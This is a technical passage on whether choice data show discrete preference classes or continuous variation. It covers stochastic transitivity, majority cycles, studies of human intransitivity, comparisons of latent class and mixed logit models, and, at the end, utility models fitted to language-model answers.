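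More flexible models would be harder to reject. A hidden Markov model with five states can approximate a gradual decline in several steps, and a random walk with large steps can come close to matching a jump. Discrete and continuous models can therefore approximate each other when preferences change over time, as they can when preferences vary across the population.

Neuroscientists have fitted both kinds of model to the choices of mice performing a visual task. A striped pattern appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a wheel to report the side. The pattern's contrast varies, so some trials are much easier than others. The models are binary logits with weights on the stimulus, a general bias towards one side, and recent trials.

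Roy, Bak and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting the dynamics of behavior in sensory decision-making experiments*, let each weight follow its own random walk, estimated the size of its steps from the data, and allowed larger changes between sessions. They applied the method to animals that were still learning, as well as to rats and people in other tasks, and found that individual mice learned in very different ways. A drifting weight describes learning naturally, because an animal may come to rely on the pattern over thousands of trials without passing through a few fixed strategies.

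Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, fitted a hidden Markov model with three states to the choices of 37 mice that had already learned the task. In the state they call "engaged", choices depended strongly on the pattern. In the other two, the mouse favoured the left or the right and made many more errors. The states typically lasted for tens to hundreds of trials, often changed several times in a session, and were similar across mice. The model predicted held-out choices better than a model with a single set of weights, even one that allowed for occasional random errors.

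Ashwood and colleagues argue that these results contradict both a fixed strategy and one that evolves slowly. The evidence against fixed weights is strong. The hidden-state model's better fit is weaker evidence for jumps, because drifting weights would also fit better than fixed ones. High probabilities of being in one state or another are also inconclusive, as they were for class membership. The similarity of the states across animals is stronger evidence, though mice that drifted over the same range could also produce similar states. The most relevant test compares how well the hidden-state and drifting-weight models predict the same held-out trials.

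The two studies are compatible because they concern different stages of training. Weights could drift while an animal learns and then alternate between a few settings once it has learned. An animal may also switch between distinct states within a session while the weights of each state shift from week to week.

### A design that could separate the models

A study meant to distinguish classes from continuous variation, and switching from drift, needs long runs of choices from each unit. In the examples above, 100 well-targeted choices were enough to show moderate gaps between units, but distinguishing gradual drift from a single switch took nearly 300. Real studies with several weights would need more. With a fixed budget, long runs from fewer units will usually be more informative than short runs from many, as long as there are enough units to show the shape of the distribution.

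The attributes should vary continuously and over a wide range. Small differences between options locate the point where a unit is indifferent, and large ones reduce the influence of the noise. Varying the trade-off separately from the overall size of the differences also helps distinguish a unit with different tastes from one that merely chooses more erratically.

The analyst should record the order of the choices and randomise the order of the menus. Otherwise a trend in the attributes, such as prices that rise through the session, could look like a change in the weights. Repeating a few menus at random points in the session gives a simple check, because differences in the options cannot explain different answers to the same menu.

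The analyst should then fit models with fixed weights for everyone, classes of units, a continuous distribution across units, hidden states and drifting weights, all to the same data and with the same attribute terms. Mixtures of normals and hidden states that drift are also worth including, since the truth may lie between the extremes. To compare models of how units differ, the analyst can hold out later choices by the same units. To compare switching with drift, it is better to hold out choices scattered through each run, which tests the models' predictions during a change as well as before and after it.

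A small difference in predictive accuracy is hard to interpret unless the analyst knows how large a difference to expect. To find out, the analyst can simulate data from the best switching model, with the same menus and the same number of choices, fit both the switching and drift models to the data, and then repeat the process with data from the best drift model. If the differences in accuracy from the two sets of simulations overlap, the runs were too short or the attributes too similar to tell the models apart. The same method works for gaps between clusters. The analyst can fit a distribution that puts at least some minimum share of units in the gap, and check whether this constraint worsens the fit more than it would in data simulated from that distribution.

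## What inconsistent pairwise choices show

Some patterns of pairwise choice are impossible under a given model, whatever its parameters. Finding such a pattern rules out the model without a close comparison of predictive accuracy. However, it usually rules out only a particular shape of the mixing distribution, and rarely all discrete-class models or all continuous ones.

### Three forms of stochastic transitivity

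Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. When choices vary, the condition has to be about probabilities, and it has three common versions. All three apply when A is chosen over B at least half the time and B is chosen over C at least half the time.

- **Weak stochastic transitivity:** A beats C at least half the time.
- **Moderate stochastic transitivity:** A beats C at least as often as the smaller of the other two rates.
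- **Strong stochastic transitivity:** A beats C at least as often as the larger of the other two rates.

If A is chosen over B 60% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, weak stochastic transitivity requires A to be chosen over C at least 50% of the time, the moderate form at least 60% and the strong form at least 80%.

Plain logit satisfies the strong form. So does any model that gives each option one score, u, and applies the same increasing noise curve F to every difference in scores:

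P(A over B) = F(u(A) − u(B))

If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. It is at least as large as either of them, so A beats C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C.

Actual choices often violate the strong form. He and Natenzon's *Moderate Utility* describes a 1969 experiment in which Tversky and Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. Two rectangles had equal areas, and the inmates chose each half the time when comparing the two. They picked a third, slightly larger rectangle 85% of the time against the one with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time against the one with a different shape. One score per rectangle cannot explain this, because the two smaller rectangles would need the same score. Differences in taste are not a natural explanation either, since the question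 had a correct answer. The more likely cause is that areas are harder to compare when shapes differ.

Variation in weights can produce the same pattern. Suppose three options have the attributes A = (1, 0), B = (1.1, 0) and C = (0, 1). The weights on the two attributes, β₁ and β₂, are independent normals with mean 1 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 1, and other noise is negligible. Everyone with a positive β₁ prefers B to A, so B is chosen over A 97.7% of the time. A is chosen over C 50% of the time because the two weights have the same mean. B's utility exceeds C's by 1.1β₁ − β₂, which has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1.14, so B is chosen over C only 53.5% of the time. The strong form would require at least 97.7%. Almost everyone prefers B to A because of B's small advantage on the first attribute, but replacing A with B changes the choice against C only for the few people who were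 nearly indifferent between A and C.

Discrete classes can also produce this pattern. If half the population has weights of 20 and 10 on the two attributes and the other half has weights of 10 and 20, with ordinary logit noise, B is chosen over A 81% of the time, but A and B are each chosen over C only about 50% of the time.

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives an example from pooled data on snack choices. KitKat beat M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's beat fruit snacks 58% of the time, but KitKat beat fruit snacks only 61% of the time. Chocolate and fruit may be hard to compare, or a large minority may always prefer fruit while most people who like chocolate prefer KitKat. Si tested both explanations on data from this experiment and from one in which people judged the similarity of images. The explanation based on differences between people accounted for more of the data than the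 one based on difficulty, even though it was more restrictive. This is good evidence that variation between people is enough to explain the inconsistencies, but difficult comparisons may still have contributed.

### Moderate utility

He and Natenzon study a model, proposed by Henry Halff in 1976, that divides the difference in scores by a distance between the options:

P(i over j) = F((u(i) − u(j)) / d(i, j))

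Here F is increasing and symmetric, so equal scores give a probability of one half. The distance d measures how different two options are, and a direct route is never longer than a detour through a third option. For a given difference in scores, a greater distance brings the choice closer to a coin flip. He and Natenzon prove that choices among a finite set of options fit this model exactly when they satisfy moderate transitivity. (Their version is slightly stricter than the one above, but no finite data set could reveal the difference.)

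One direction of the proof is short. Suppose A scores at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C. The score gap between A and C is the sum of the two smaller gaps, and the distance between A and C is at most the sum of the two smaller distances. The ratio for A and C is therefore at least

(gap AB + gap BC) / (distance AB + distance BC)

This is a weighted average of the ratios for the two smaller steps, so it cannot be below the smaller of those ratios. For the other direction, He and Natenzon construct suitable scores and distances from the choice probabilities.

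The worked example fits this model. The scores are the mean utilities, and the distance is the standard deviation of the utility difference. A and C each score 1, and B scores 1.1. A and B are 0.05 apart, so the gap of 0.1 gives a ratio of 2 and a 97.7% probability of choosing B. B and C are 1.14 apart, so the same gap gives a ratio of 0.09 and a 53.5% probability of choosing B. Nested logit also fits the model, even though it has only one set of weights, so a violation of the strong form does not establish that weights vary.

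In *Random Choice and Differentiation* (2023), He and Natenzon study models with linear utility and no separate noise. They assume that everybody welcomes at least one kind of change, such as a lower price. Moderate transitivity and a technical condition called balance then hold for all options only if the weights have an elliptical distribution, such as the normal distribution. Points of equal density in such a distribution form ellipses, or their equivalents in more dimensions, around a common centre.

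With three or more attributes, the theorem offers a test for clusters in principle, since two separate clusters do not form ellipses. But with two attributes, if everybody gives one of them the same weight, an elliptical distribution only has to be symmetric. The other weight could then come from two equal, well-separated normal distributions, and pairwise choices would still satisfy moderate transitivity everywhere. The theorem also excludes logit noise, which He and Natenzon note causes systematic departures from their conditions.

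### Majority cycles

In a majority cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each more than half the time. This violates even the weak form. Normal weights cannot produce such a cycle if utility is a weighted sum of the attributes. With mean weights μ, the probability that x beats y is

P(x over y) = Φ(μ·(x − y) / s(x, y))

where s(x, y) is the standard deviation of the utility difference. The option with the higher mean utility therefore wins every pair, and mean utilities cannot form a cycle.

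Adding logit noise does not change this, because the difference between two extreme-value terms is symmetric around zero. Adding squares and products of the attributes does not change it either. A mixed logit restricted to normal weights therefore cannot approximate every random utility model. McFadden and Train's theorem is not subject to this limit because it does not restrict the shape of G. The same argument applies to any distribution that is symmetric around its mean, so two logit classes of equal size cannot produce a majority cycle either.

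Three classes of choosers can produce a cycle in pairwise choices even if every chooser is transitive. Suppose a third of choosers rank the options A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox from the theory of voting. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe how one person could produce the same cycle. A professor who teaches in a different building on each of Monday, Wednesday and Friday offers to meet a student at whichever of two places is closer. Each building gives a different ranking of the three possible meeting places by distance.

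In a two-thirds cycle, exactly two thirds of choosers pick A over B, two thirds pick B over C, and two thirds pick C over A. Any ranking agrees with at most two of these choices, so if choosers make no errors, everyone must agree with exactly two and rank the options ABC, BCA or CAB. Their weights need not form three clusters, however, because the strength of preference in each group could vary continuously from almost nothing upwards. The distribution of weights would then have three arms that meet where all the options are equally good, and it could have its only peak there.

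Two rankings are enough to produce a weaker cycle. Suppose A, B and C have 2, 1 and 0 units of a single attribute, whose weight is −1 for 60% of choosers and 2 for the other 40%, with logit noise for everyone. A beats B and B beats C 51.4% of the time, but C beats A 53.6% of the time. When the options differ by one unit, the minority wins because its members choose more consistently. At a difference of two units, the minority's choices can't become much more consistent, so the majority wins because it is larger.

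A skewed continuous distribution with one peak can also produce a majority cycle. For example, if the weight is an exponential variable with mean 1, shifted down by 0.88, about 58% of choosers have a negative weight, but a long tail of strongly positive weights makes the average positive. A then beats B 50.9% of the time, B beats C 50.9% of the time, and C beats A 51.2% of the time. A majority cycle therefore does not show that the population has classes, though it does rule out symmetric distributions of weights.

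There is also a limit on the cycles that transitive choosers can produce. Since each ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements,

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

Every random utility model satisfies the triangle inequality. If A is chosen over B 90% of the time and B is chosen over C 90% of the time, A must be chosen over C at least 80% of the time. A rate of 70% would satisfy weak transitivity, but no mixed logit with fixed utilities could produce it.

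| Condition violated | Models excluded | Models still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Strong transitivity | One score per option with a common noise curve, including plain logit | Classes, continuous weights, one set of weights with correlated noise |
| Moderate transitivity | Nested logit, and normal weights with normal or negligible noise | Some class models and some continuous distributions |
| Weak transitivity | Any symmetric distribution of weights, including normal weights and two equal logit classes | Unequal classes, three or more classes, lopsided continuous distributions |
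| Triangle inequality | Every random utility model with fixed utilities and the same distribution for all pairs | Intransitive preferences, utilities that depend on the menu, some kinds of response error |

### Cycles in one person's choices

In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that some people have intransitive preferences. He offered eight students repeated choices between five gambles, in which larger prizes came with smaller chances of winning. He had selected the eight from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to cycles. Each student faced every pair 20 times, and Tversky treated violations of weak transitivity as evidence of intransitivity. (Researchers have since run transitivity tests on language models, which a later section covers.)

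Regenwetter and colleagues object that a person whose ranking changes can violate weak transitivity without ever being intransitive. They propose a model in which a person draws a ranking from a fixed distribution for each choice and follows it without error. With up to five options, some distribution of rankings can produce a given set of choice probabilities if and only if those probabilities satisfy every triangle inequality. In Tversky's data, the choice proportions of six of the eight students violated at least one of these inequalities, but only one student's violations were clearly larger than chance would explain.

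They then ran a similar experiment with 18 students, without selecting them for inconsistency. Each student made 20 choices for every pair in three sets of five gambles. Only one student violated the model significantly, in two of the three sets. With 54 tests at the 5% level, we would expect two or three significant results by chance. The test was reasonably powerful, since it rejected the model in about 77% of data sets simulated from randomly chosen alternatives. The results therefore provide little evidence of intransitive preferences, although the test assumes that a person's choices are independent.

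Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence for intransitivity was weak, but argued that choice proportions cannot settle the question. Suppose two people each answer three pairwise questions in 100 separate blocks. The first has the ranking A, B, C in 33 blocks, C, A, B in 33 and B, C, A in 34. The second is intransitive in every block, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A in 66 blocks and the reverse in the other 34. Both people choose A over B, B over C and C over A in almost identical proportions, about two thirds of the blocks.

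| | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always transitive | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Never transitive | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Both people satisfy the triangle inequality. To tell them apart, the analyst must look at which answers occur in the same block. Panel data are more informative than separate totals for the same reason, though here the unit is the block.

Birnbaum prefers a true-and-error model, in which a person keeps one set of preferences, transitive or not, throughout a block but sometimes makes errors. Asking each question twice per block reveals the error rate. If a person gives the wrong answer with probability e, the two answers disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so disagreement in 18% of blocks implies an error rate of 10%. The analyst can then estimate how often each combination of preferences occurs.

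The two sides therefore disagree about how long preferences last. In Regenwetter and colleagues' model, a person draws a new ranking for every choice, so the choices are independent. In Birnbaum's model, preferences persist for a block and only the errors are independent. Birnbaum found evidence for persistence in Regenwetter and colleagues' data. For 15 of the 18 students, answers were less similar when repetitions were further apart, which would be unlikely if each choice were an independent draw.

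Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) argued in *Reply* that Birnbaum's tests of independence had unknown false-positive rates and that the results did not replicate within participants. Birnbaum answered that their own simulations put the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test at 4.7%, which makes the test slightly conservative. Regenwetter and colleagues had also argued that analysing combinations of answers would require much larger experiments. These concerns about particular tests and small samples are reasonable, but they do not rebut Birnbaum's example of two people with nearly the same proportions and completely different preferences.

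### Repeated sessions

For *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) collected the larger data set that his method needs. Students completed 30 short sessions within two hours, answering every question twice in each session. The gambles had three equally likely prizes, such as X = ($15, $15, $3), Y = ($10, $10, $10) and Z = ($27, $5, $5). If the gambles are played independently, X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. Someone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle, with X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

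Birnbaum analysed answers from 22 students, after excluding two who seemed to answer at random. For 20 of them, the most common pattern was transitive. Seven showed significant evidence of intransitive preferences at least some of the time, and 14 showed evidence that their preferences changed during the study. For 21 of the 22, answers tended to differ more between sessions that were further apart. A model in which preferences are drawn independently for every choice does not predict this pattern over time.

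One student began with mostly transitive answers, but in the last eight sessions preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X every time, in all four sets of gambles. Over the whole study, the student's choice proportions still satisfied every triangle inequality. The responses of this student and two others departed significantly from the true-and-error model, which suggests that its assumptions are only approximate. But this student's 64 identical cycles in a row over the last eight sessions are strong evidence of intransitive choice, even without a model of errors.

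No mixed logit with fixed utilities can plausibly explain that run. If the student drew new weights for every choice, the triangle inequality would limit the probability of this cycle to (2/3)³, or about 0.30, each time. If the student kept the same weights, the three utility differences around the cycle would add up to zero, which would limit the product of the three logit probabilities to 1/8. Both limits apply to every mixing distribution, discrete or continuous.

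Keeping the weights fixed also makes the two directions of a cycle equally likely. He and Natenzon describe the underlying result, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proved for plain logit:

P(A over B) × P(B over C) × P(C over A) = P(B over A) × P(C over B) × P(A over C)

Averaging both sides over G preserves the equality. So if units keep the same weights across the three choices, a mixed logit predicts that cycles in the two directions will be equally common. A clear imbalance would rule out all such models, whether their weights fall into discrete classes or vary continuously. It would not by itself show that preferences are intransitive, because people with transitive preferences could produce an imbalance if they made more errors on some questions than on others.

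Combinations of answers can also show that a person has moved from one ranking to another, but the underlying weights may have changed gradually. Birnbaum gives an example in which a single parameter, which controls how a person weighs probabilities, falls gradually from 0.7 to 0.4. The person's ranking of five gambles starts as A, B, C, D, E, then becomes B, C, A, D, E, then D, C, E, B, A, and finally E, D, C, B, A. Each change is abrupt because rankings are discrete, even though the parameter changes smoothly.

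## Comparisons of the two models on human choices and simulated data

Researchers in transport and marketing have often fitted latent class and random-coefficient models to the same choices, and neither model consistently performs better. The result depends on which weights can vary in each model, how many choices each person makes and what the analyst wants to predict. Researchers have seldom been able to tell from predictive success whether the types in a latent class model are real. Simulations help explain why, because the researcher knows the true distribution of weights and can see what each model gets wrong.

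### Travel surveys

Greene and Hensher's three-class model fitted the choices of their 274 drivers better than their random-coefficient model did, by 62 log-likelihood points, but the three-class model had 16 more parameters. After the BIC penalty for parameters, the random-coefficient model leads by about 5 log-likelihood points if each of the 4,384 choices counts as an observation, but the three-class model leads by about 17 if each driver counts as one.

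The two models also make different forecasts. If the trip on the two-lane road took 50% longer, the random-coefficient model predicts that the road's share would fall by 9.3 percentage points, while the latent class model predicts a fall of only 3.0 points. The average value of an hour saved on that road is about NZ$7.40 in the random-coefficient model and NZ$3.60 in the latent class model. Greene and Hensher called the comparison inconclusive, although the latent class model had stronger statistical support.

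Shen, Sakata and Hashimoto (2006), in *A Comparison between Latent Class Model and Mixed Logit Model for Transport Mode Choice*, found a clearer advantage for latent classes in two surveys in Osaka. The surveys had 467 and 453 respondents, who each made eight choices between monorail, car and bus. In the first survey, the log-likelihood was −2853 for plain logit, −2321 for a model with normally distributed weights on the time attributes, and −1955 for three latent classes. The corresponding values in the second survey were −2792, −2391 and −1714.

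Much of this advantage may come from the constants for each mode, which express a general liking for monorail, car or bus. In the first survey, the largest class, with 59% of respondents, had practically no chance of choosing the car. The random-coefficient model gave everyone the same constants, so it could not represent people who rule out a mode. The surveys are good evidence that attachment to particular modes varies, but weak evidence that there are three distinct kinds of attachment. The continuous model was too restricted for a fair test, as it was in Greene and Hensher's study of drivers. Shen and colleagues declined to conclude that latent class models are better in general.

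### Discrete values against a normal distribution

Hess, Bierlaire and Polak (2007), in *A systematic comparison of continuous and discrete mixture models*, made a fairer comparison by letting the same weights vary in both models. Their discrete mixtures give each weight its own list of possible values, with a share of people for each value. With two values for time and two for cost, a person can have any of four combinations, whereas a latent class fixes all the weights together. Hancock and Buckell (2025), in *A generalised discrete mixture model to better capture preference heterogeneity in discrete choice data*, later revisited this form as a third option for health economists.

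Hess and colleagues first used a Danish survey of 1,723 travellers, who each made about eight choices between a slow, cheap trip and a fast, expensive one. For shopping trips, the log-likelihood was −881 for plain logit, −850 when the value of time had a lognormal distribution and −845 when it had two possible values. Adding a third value improved the log-likelihood by less than one point. The two-value model also fit best for the other five trip purposes, after adjustment for the number of parameters.

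In the two-value model, 21% of shoppers value an hour at about 103 kroner and the rest value it at about 14. The lognormal distribution puts 63% of shoppers between those two figures, where the two-value model has none. Even so, the models give similar average values, 33 and 30 kroner, and their log-likelihoods differ by only 4 points.

To test the models against known preferences, Hess and colleagues simulated 10,776 choices by 1,347 travellers. Every traveller had the same cost weight, while the time weight followed one of four distributions. The table gives the log-likelihoods for one data set per distribution, with the number of parameters in brackets.

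| True distribution of the time weight | Normal model | Discrete model |
|---|---|---|
| Two types | −4,122 (4) | −4,007 (5), two values |
| Three types | −4,156 (4) | −4,121 (7), three values |
| One normal | −3,914 (3) | −3,909 (13), six values |
| Two normals | −4,406 (3) | −4,363 (11), five values |

The discrete model performs clearly better when the population has separate types or its distribution of preferences has two peaks. When the true distribution is a single normal, the discrete model's ten extra parameters improve the fit by only 5 points, so the normal model is the better choice. Both models recover the average value of time and its spread fairly well in all four cases.

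When the simulated travellers were of two types, the normal model showed highly significant variation in the cost weight, although every traveller had the same cost weight. The discrete model produced the same error when it had too few values, such as two values for three types. An analyst who uses the wrong distribution for one weight may therefore report nonexistent variation in another.

In the simulation with two normals, the number of fitted values is again a poor guide to the number of groups. The two groups were centred on −0.3 and −0.8, but the best discrete model had five values. Three of them, with 50% of the travellers, lay between −0.4 and 0, and the other two lay at about −0.65 and −0.95. An analyst could infer the two groups from this arrangement, but would have reported five groups by treating each value as a separate type.

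### Consumer choices

Latent class models have done less well in marketing studies where the continuous models also let all the weights vary. In *Comparing Alternative Models of Heterogeneity in Consumer Choice Behavior*, the economists Michael Keane and Nada Wasi compared six models and found that none dominated. Latent classes and normally distributed weights usually did worse than the generalised logit, mixtures of normals, and a model that fixes the sign of weights such as the one on price. Another version of the paper uses BIC to compare five models on ten data sets. The generalised logit did best on four, while mixtures of normals and the scaled logit did best on three each. Latent classes and a single normal distribution did not do best on any.

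Keane and Wasi (2016), in *How to Model Consumer Heterogeneity?*, examined where each model succeeds. In one experiment, 178 people each made 16 choices between two pizza delivery services that differed in eight attributes. On a version of the BIC (lower is better), the generalised logit scored 2,886, mixtures of normals 2,919, a single normal 2,933, four latent classes 3,115 and plain logit 3,378. The four-class model fitted slightly worse than the single normal despite having more than twice as many parameters.

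The classes nevertheless look like a sensible division of the market. One, with 36% of respondents, put great weight on fresh ingredients, and another, with 23%, on hot delivery. A third, with 32%, gave modest weight to everything. The model that produced these classes ranked fourth of the six, so their recognisable descriptions may not be evidence of real types. Keane and Wasi cite a 1995 study by Elrod and Keane, which found that latent class models tend to understate how much preferences vary and therefore fit poorly.

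Mixtures of normals substantially outperformed the generalised logit and the single normal in two of Keane and Wasi's three case studies. They did especially well on records of actual frozen pizza purchases by 129 households. This is evidence against a single normal distribution of tastes, but not necessarily evidence that people fall into separate groups.

Andrews, Ainslie and Currim (2002) reached a more favourable conclusion about latent classes in *An Empirical Comparison of Logit Choice Models with Discrete Versus Continuous Representations of Heterogeneity*. They simulated household purchases like those that supermarket scanners record. Continuous models fitted the purchases used for estimation better, but both kinds of model recovered the households' weights and predicted later purchases about equally well. When each household made few purchases, however, the continuous models did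 very poorly.

### Predictions for strangers and for known people

Even within one data set, the best model can depend on whether the analyst knows a person's earlier choices. Hess and van Cranenburgh studied trips by 373 people who chose among up to six modes, including car, bus and walking. They estimated each model on a median of 23 trips per person and measured the average probability it gave to the mode people chose on other trips.

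| Model | Log-likelihood | Probability for new people | Probability given earlier trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | −3,236 | 0.778 | 0.774 |
| Three latent classes | −2,552 | 0.766 | 0.825 |
| Standard continuous distributions | −2,251 | 0.739 | 0.857 |
| Flexible distribution | −2,179 | 0.762 | 0.855 |

Plain logit had by far the worst fit but gave the highest average probability to the choices of new people. On a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, the differences were smaller and the flexible distribution did slightly better than the others. When the models could use a person's earlier trips, both continuous models did better than the three-class model, and plain logit did worst.

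The reversal occurs because a model with varying weights gets most of its advantage from accounting for similarities among one person's choices, which doesn't help it forecast for someone whose earlier choices are unknown. These similarities accounted for more than 90% of the improvement in fit in every model that Hess and van Cranenburgh tested, on these trips and on a survey about vaccines.

Hess and van Cranenburgh also re-estimated the models without linking trips by the same person. The three-class model then fitted better than either continuous model, with a log-likelihood of −2,979, compared with −3,007 for the flexible distribution and −3,121 for the standard ones. Data from the same 373 travellers could thus favour either classes or continuous variation, depending on whether the models linked each person's trips.

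Both models may describe the travellers incorrectly. Hess and van Cranenburgh simulated 20 data sets from the fitted model with standard continuous distributions. In these data sets, that model predicted the choices of new people about as well as plain logit did, but with the real travellers it did clearly worse than plain logit. Its assumptions about how preferences vary must therefore be wrong in some way. One possible cause is that people usually return by the mode they set out on, which makes each person's choices more alike than stable tastes would.

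### Simulated segments

Even when a population consists of segments, a latent class model may not be the best way to find them. *Preference-based Segments from Mixed Logit, Latent Class, and Latent Class Mixed Logit Models* (Campos-Requena and Vásquez-Lavin, 2025) compares how accurately three models sorted simulated consumers into segments: one with latent classes, one with random coefficients, and one with random coefficients within classes. The ordinary latent class model was the most accurate only when there were two segments. When preferences varied more, estimating each consumer's weights from one of the two class models and forming segments from those estimates worked better than using the classes the model predicted.

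Some analysts give each class a different kind of model to look for people who decide in different ways. A class with its own model usually has its own weights as well, so ordinary differences in taste may look like different ways of deciding. *What is really uncovered by mixing different model structures* compares this approach with model averaging, which estimates the models separately and then combines their results. Model averaging accurately recovered the processes behind several simulated data sets. In one of two real surveys, it found significantly less variation in how people decide than analysts have sought to uncover with latent classes.

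### Classes in a population that has none

Psychologists have studied a related error, in which fitting a mixture model to a single group produces several classes because the data are not normal. For example, weekly exercise in a population might follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour, so that most people exercise little and the numbers decline smoothly. A mixture of two normal distributions, one for 78% of people with a mean of 0.57 hours and a standard deviation of 0.41, and one for the other 22% with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1, improves the expected log-likelihood over the best single normal by at least 0.16 nats per person. With 100 people the expected gain is at least 16 nats, while the BIC penalty for three extra parameters is about 7, so the analyst would report a minority of keen exercisers in a population with no separate groups.

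*Distributional Assumptions of Growth Mixture Models* (Bauer and Curran, 2003) demonstrated the problem for growth mixture models, which look for groups that develop differently over time, such as children whose aggression rises or falls with age, and assume normal variation around each group's average path. When Bauer and Curran simulated a single group with non-normal measurements, models with several classes appeared to be the best. The estimates within those classes were largely uninterpretable, and could hide real relationships with other variables or show false ones.

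Lubke and Neale (2006) were more optimistic in *Distinguishing Between Latent Classes and Continuous Factors*. They simulated data from populations with classes, continuous factors or both, and fitted models of each kind. Comparing the fits usually identified the right kind of model, and did so more reliably when the classes were far apart and each had many members. If the analyst fitted only latent class models to data from continuous factors, the comparison could select too many classes. A follow-up study in 2008 found that classes and factors could still be distinguished when the answers were binary or on a five-point scale.

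The two results are compatible because Lubke and Neale's candidate models included the one that had generated the data, while Bauer and Curran's required every class to be normal and so needed extra classes to fit a non-normal shape. Real choice data are more like Bauer and Curran's case, since nobody knows the correct distribution of weights in advance. Comparing classes with a single normal distribution is therefore a weak test of whether types exist, and the continuous alternatives should include skewed distributions.

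### Categories and dimensions in psychology

Psychologists have long debated whether a condition such as depression is a category that some people belong to or the far end of a range that includes everyone. Paul Meehl developed taxometric methods to investigate this by checking several indicators, such as symptoms, for patterns that a category would produce and a continuum would not.

One of these methods sorts people by their score on one symptom, divides them into slices and measures the covariance of two other symptoms within each slice. Suppose two categories differ by 2 units on every symptom, and the symptoms are unrelated within each category. If a share q of the people in a slice belong to the second category, the covariance there is

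q(1 − q) × 2 × 2

This is 1.00 for an even mixture, 0.36 if q is 10% and 0.04 if q is 1%. A graph of the covariance across the slices therefore peaks where the categories mix most evenly. If a single normally distributed trait with normal noise produces all the symptoms, the graph is flat.

Graphs of real data can be ambiguous. For example, a skewed trait can make the curve rise at one end, as a small category would. Researchers therefore began to simulate two comparison datasets, one with categories and one with continuous traits, that both imitate the distributions and correlations of the real indicators. The comparison curve fit index measures which simulated curve the real one resembles more. It runs from 0 to 1, and values above 0.5 mean the real curve is closer to the one simulated with categories.

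*Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) combined 317 findings from 183 articles that used this index. Findings supporting continuous dimensions outnumbered those supporting categories by five to one. None of the 17 areas of research supported categories overall, and findings on mental disorders were no more likely to support them than findings on normal variation in traits such as personality. The most plausible candidates for categories were alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder, problem gambling, autism, suicide risk and paedophilia.

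Haslam and colleagues also examined 185 findings from 96 articles that had not used the index. After adjusting for research area, they found that studies using the index were 4.88 times more likely to favour dimensions than studies that did not. They infer that many of the earlier categories were spurious. This supports using simulated comparisons in choice modelling too.

The five-to-one ratio describes symptoms and traits that researchers chose to study, so it does not apply directly to preference weights. Given the ratio, though, it is unwise to presume that people fall into distinct types when the only evidence is that a latent class model fits well.

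### Reasons to use classes anyway

One practical advantage of latent class models, whether or not the types are real, is that they are faster to estimate because they need no simulation. For the Danish shopping trips, Hess and colleagues estimated the two-value model in about a second and the continuous one in 75 seconds. Keane and Wasi note that this speed helped make latent classes popular in the 1980s and 1990s, but that simulation methods have since made the advantage much less important.

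The advantage is smaller if the analyst has to run the estimation many times. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026) points out that latent class estimation often stops at a local optimum, a solution that small changes cannot improve but that is not the best available. Expressing each class's weights as amounts of money should not change the best fit, as long as no class has a cost weight of zero. If the fit does change, the estimations with the original and converted weights have stopped at different optima. A latent class model may therefore compare poorly with another model because the analyst has not found its best-fitting solution.

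Classes are also easier to explain. *Attitudes and Latent Class Choice Models using Machine learning* (2023) argues that continuous models are harder to interpret and use because they do not identify the causes of differences in taste. A latent class model can make the probability of belonging to each class depend on characteristics such as age or income. This is convenient, but continuous models can use the same information by letting the average weights depend on those characteristics, as Greene and Hensher's formulas show.

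The best reason to use classes may be that many decisions require a small number of groups. A bus company that can sell only three kinds of season ticket has to divide its passengers into groups, even if their preferences vary smoothly. It can judge a three-class model by how well the tickets sell, without finding out whether there are exactly three kinds of passenger.

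## Mixture models fitted to language-model choices

Researchers now ask language models the kinds of questions economists ask commuters and shoppers. Most fit a single utility to the answers, but one 2026 study fitted latent classes and found that they often predict better than one utility does. The statistics are the same as for people, but it is harder to see what could belong to a class, because a single network gives every answer, whereas a survey has many respondents.

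### One utility for each model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. Each prompt called for a one-letter answer. They usually asked each question ten times, swapped the two options, asked again, and pooled the answers into one rate per pair. Their model gives each outcome a normally distributed utility with its own mean and standard deviation, independent of the others:

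P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

This model predicted choices more accurately for larger language models. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle.

The separate standard deviations make this model more flexible than plain logit. Suppose three outcomes have means of 0.2, 0 and −0.1, and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 2. The first beats the second 92% of the time and the second beats the third 52% of the time, but the first beats the third only 56% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require that last figure to be at least 92%. The model still satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, because the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

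High accuracy is also compatible with more than one class, because Mazeika and colleagues scored the fitted model on predicting which outcome in each pair the language model chose more often. If a language model followed one ranking in 90% of its answers and the reverse ranking in the rest, a single utility function would predict every majority choice correctly.

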